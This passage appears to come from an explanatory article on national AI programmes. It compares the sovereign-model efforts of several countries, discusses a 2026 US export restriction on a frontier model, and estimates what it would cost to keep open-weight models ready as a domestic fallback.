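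The British government's Sovereign AI Unit began investing £500 million in domestic companies in April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a group of British firms building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, with release planned for late 2026. The supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

| State | New developer? | Distance from the frontier | Chips and cloud |
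|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Mostly existing companies | Solar Open: 0.3% of the largest known training run | Nvidia chips, Korean clouds |
| UAE | Yes, in public research bodies | Falcon 180B: a fifth of GPT-4's compute in 2023, smaller models since | American chips, Amazon's cloud for Falcon 180B |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes, Humain | Far behind, with a focus on Arabic | American chips, its own data centres |
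| France | No, the state backed Mistral | Large 3: about 2% of the largest known run | Nvidia chips, increasingly its own data centres |
| Britain | Not at the frontier | National model due in late 2026 | Nvidia chips, a public supercomputer |

Compute is an imperfect measure because better methods can produce a good model with a smaller training run, but the gaps are so large that better methods alone are unlikely to close them. American suppliers gain from most of these programmes whether or not they produce a competitive lab. Foreign partners take part in about 70% of the national AI projects in a CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

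### What allies do when access can disappear

The June 2026 export restriction on Anthropic gave allied governments a reason to pay for their own models, even if those were weaker. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the Commerce Department's letter, but customers had learned that a dispute in Washington could stop their work. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

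Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its own system and China built another. The comparison explains why allies might duplicate an American service that works well. It is less useful for judging whether they can, because a frontier model becomes outdated much sooner than a navigation satellite.

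Governments can also use access to advanced models as a bargaining tool. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and divided countries into three groups, with 18 close allies in the most favoured one. Trump cancelled the plan that May. The June 2026 restriction initially had no exception for allies, though the government later exempted selected partners for one of the two models. Countries seeking favoured treatment may have to accept conditions, as the UAE did.

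A rough calculation suggests that the risk of briefly losing access to frontier models justifies a domestic fallback much more easily than a national frontier lab. Suppose these models add $100 billion a year to a country's economy, and there is a 5% chance each year of losing them for three months. These figures are invented, but they imply an expected loss of $1.25 billion a year. If an open-weight model on domestic computers could do 80% of the work, having it ready would save $1 billion a year. A national lab whose models could do 90% would save only another $125 million, but even the cheaper complete developer would cost about $7 billion a year.

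The paper similarly estimates that a small state could run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3. At the typical purchase price used earlier for public clusters, 64 accelerators and their share of the data centre would cost about $4 million, but serving a whole government would take many such sets.

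Open-weight models are good enough for much ordinary work, including sorting security alerts and reviewing code. Kimi K3's results in the hacking tests do not support Grogan's stronger claim that these models have reached frontier performance. A country that lost access to closed models could therefore have to defend its networks with a weaker model than its attackers used. This is the best security argument for spending more than the calculation suggests, though a national lab would help only if it could beat the free open-weight models.

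The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. China might stop its labs from publishing future models, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended open weights in a joint statement. Because of the supply risk, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough computers to run them and regularly practise switching to them. They also recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries.

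One objection is that June 2026 was an exception, because American labs earn a growing share of their income abroad, which gives Washington a commercial reason not to repeat it. The paper replies that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and cites reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. A single episode can't show whether Washington would do it again, but reasonable doubt is enough for a government to want a second option when choosing a supplier for its hospitals or tax system.

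If many allies hedge in this way, Mistral and the Korean developers may win government contracts they would not have won on quality alone. Those contracts could keep them in business for years without bringing them to the frontier.
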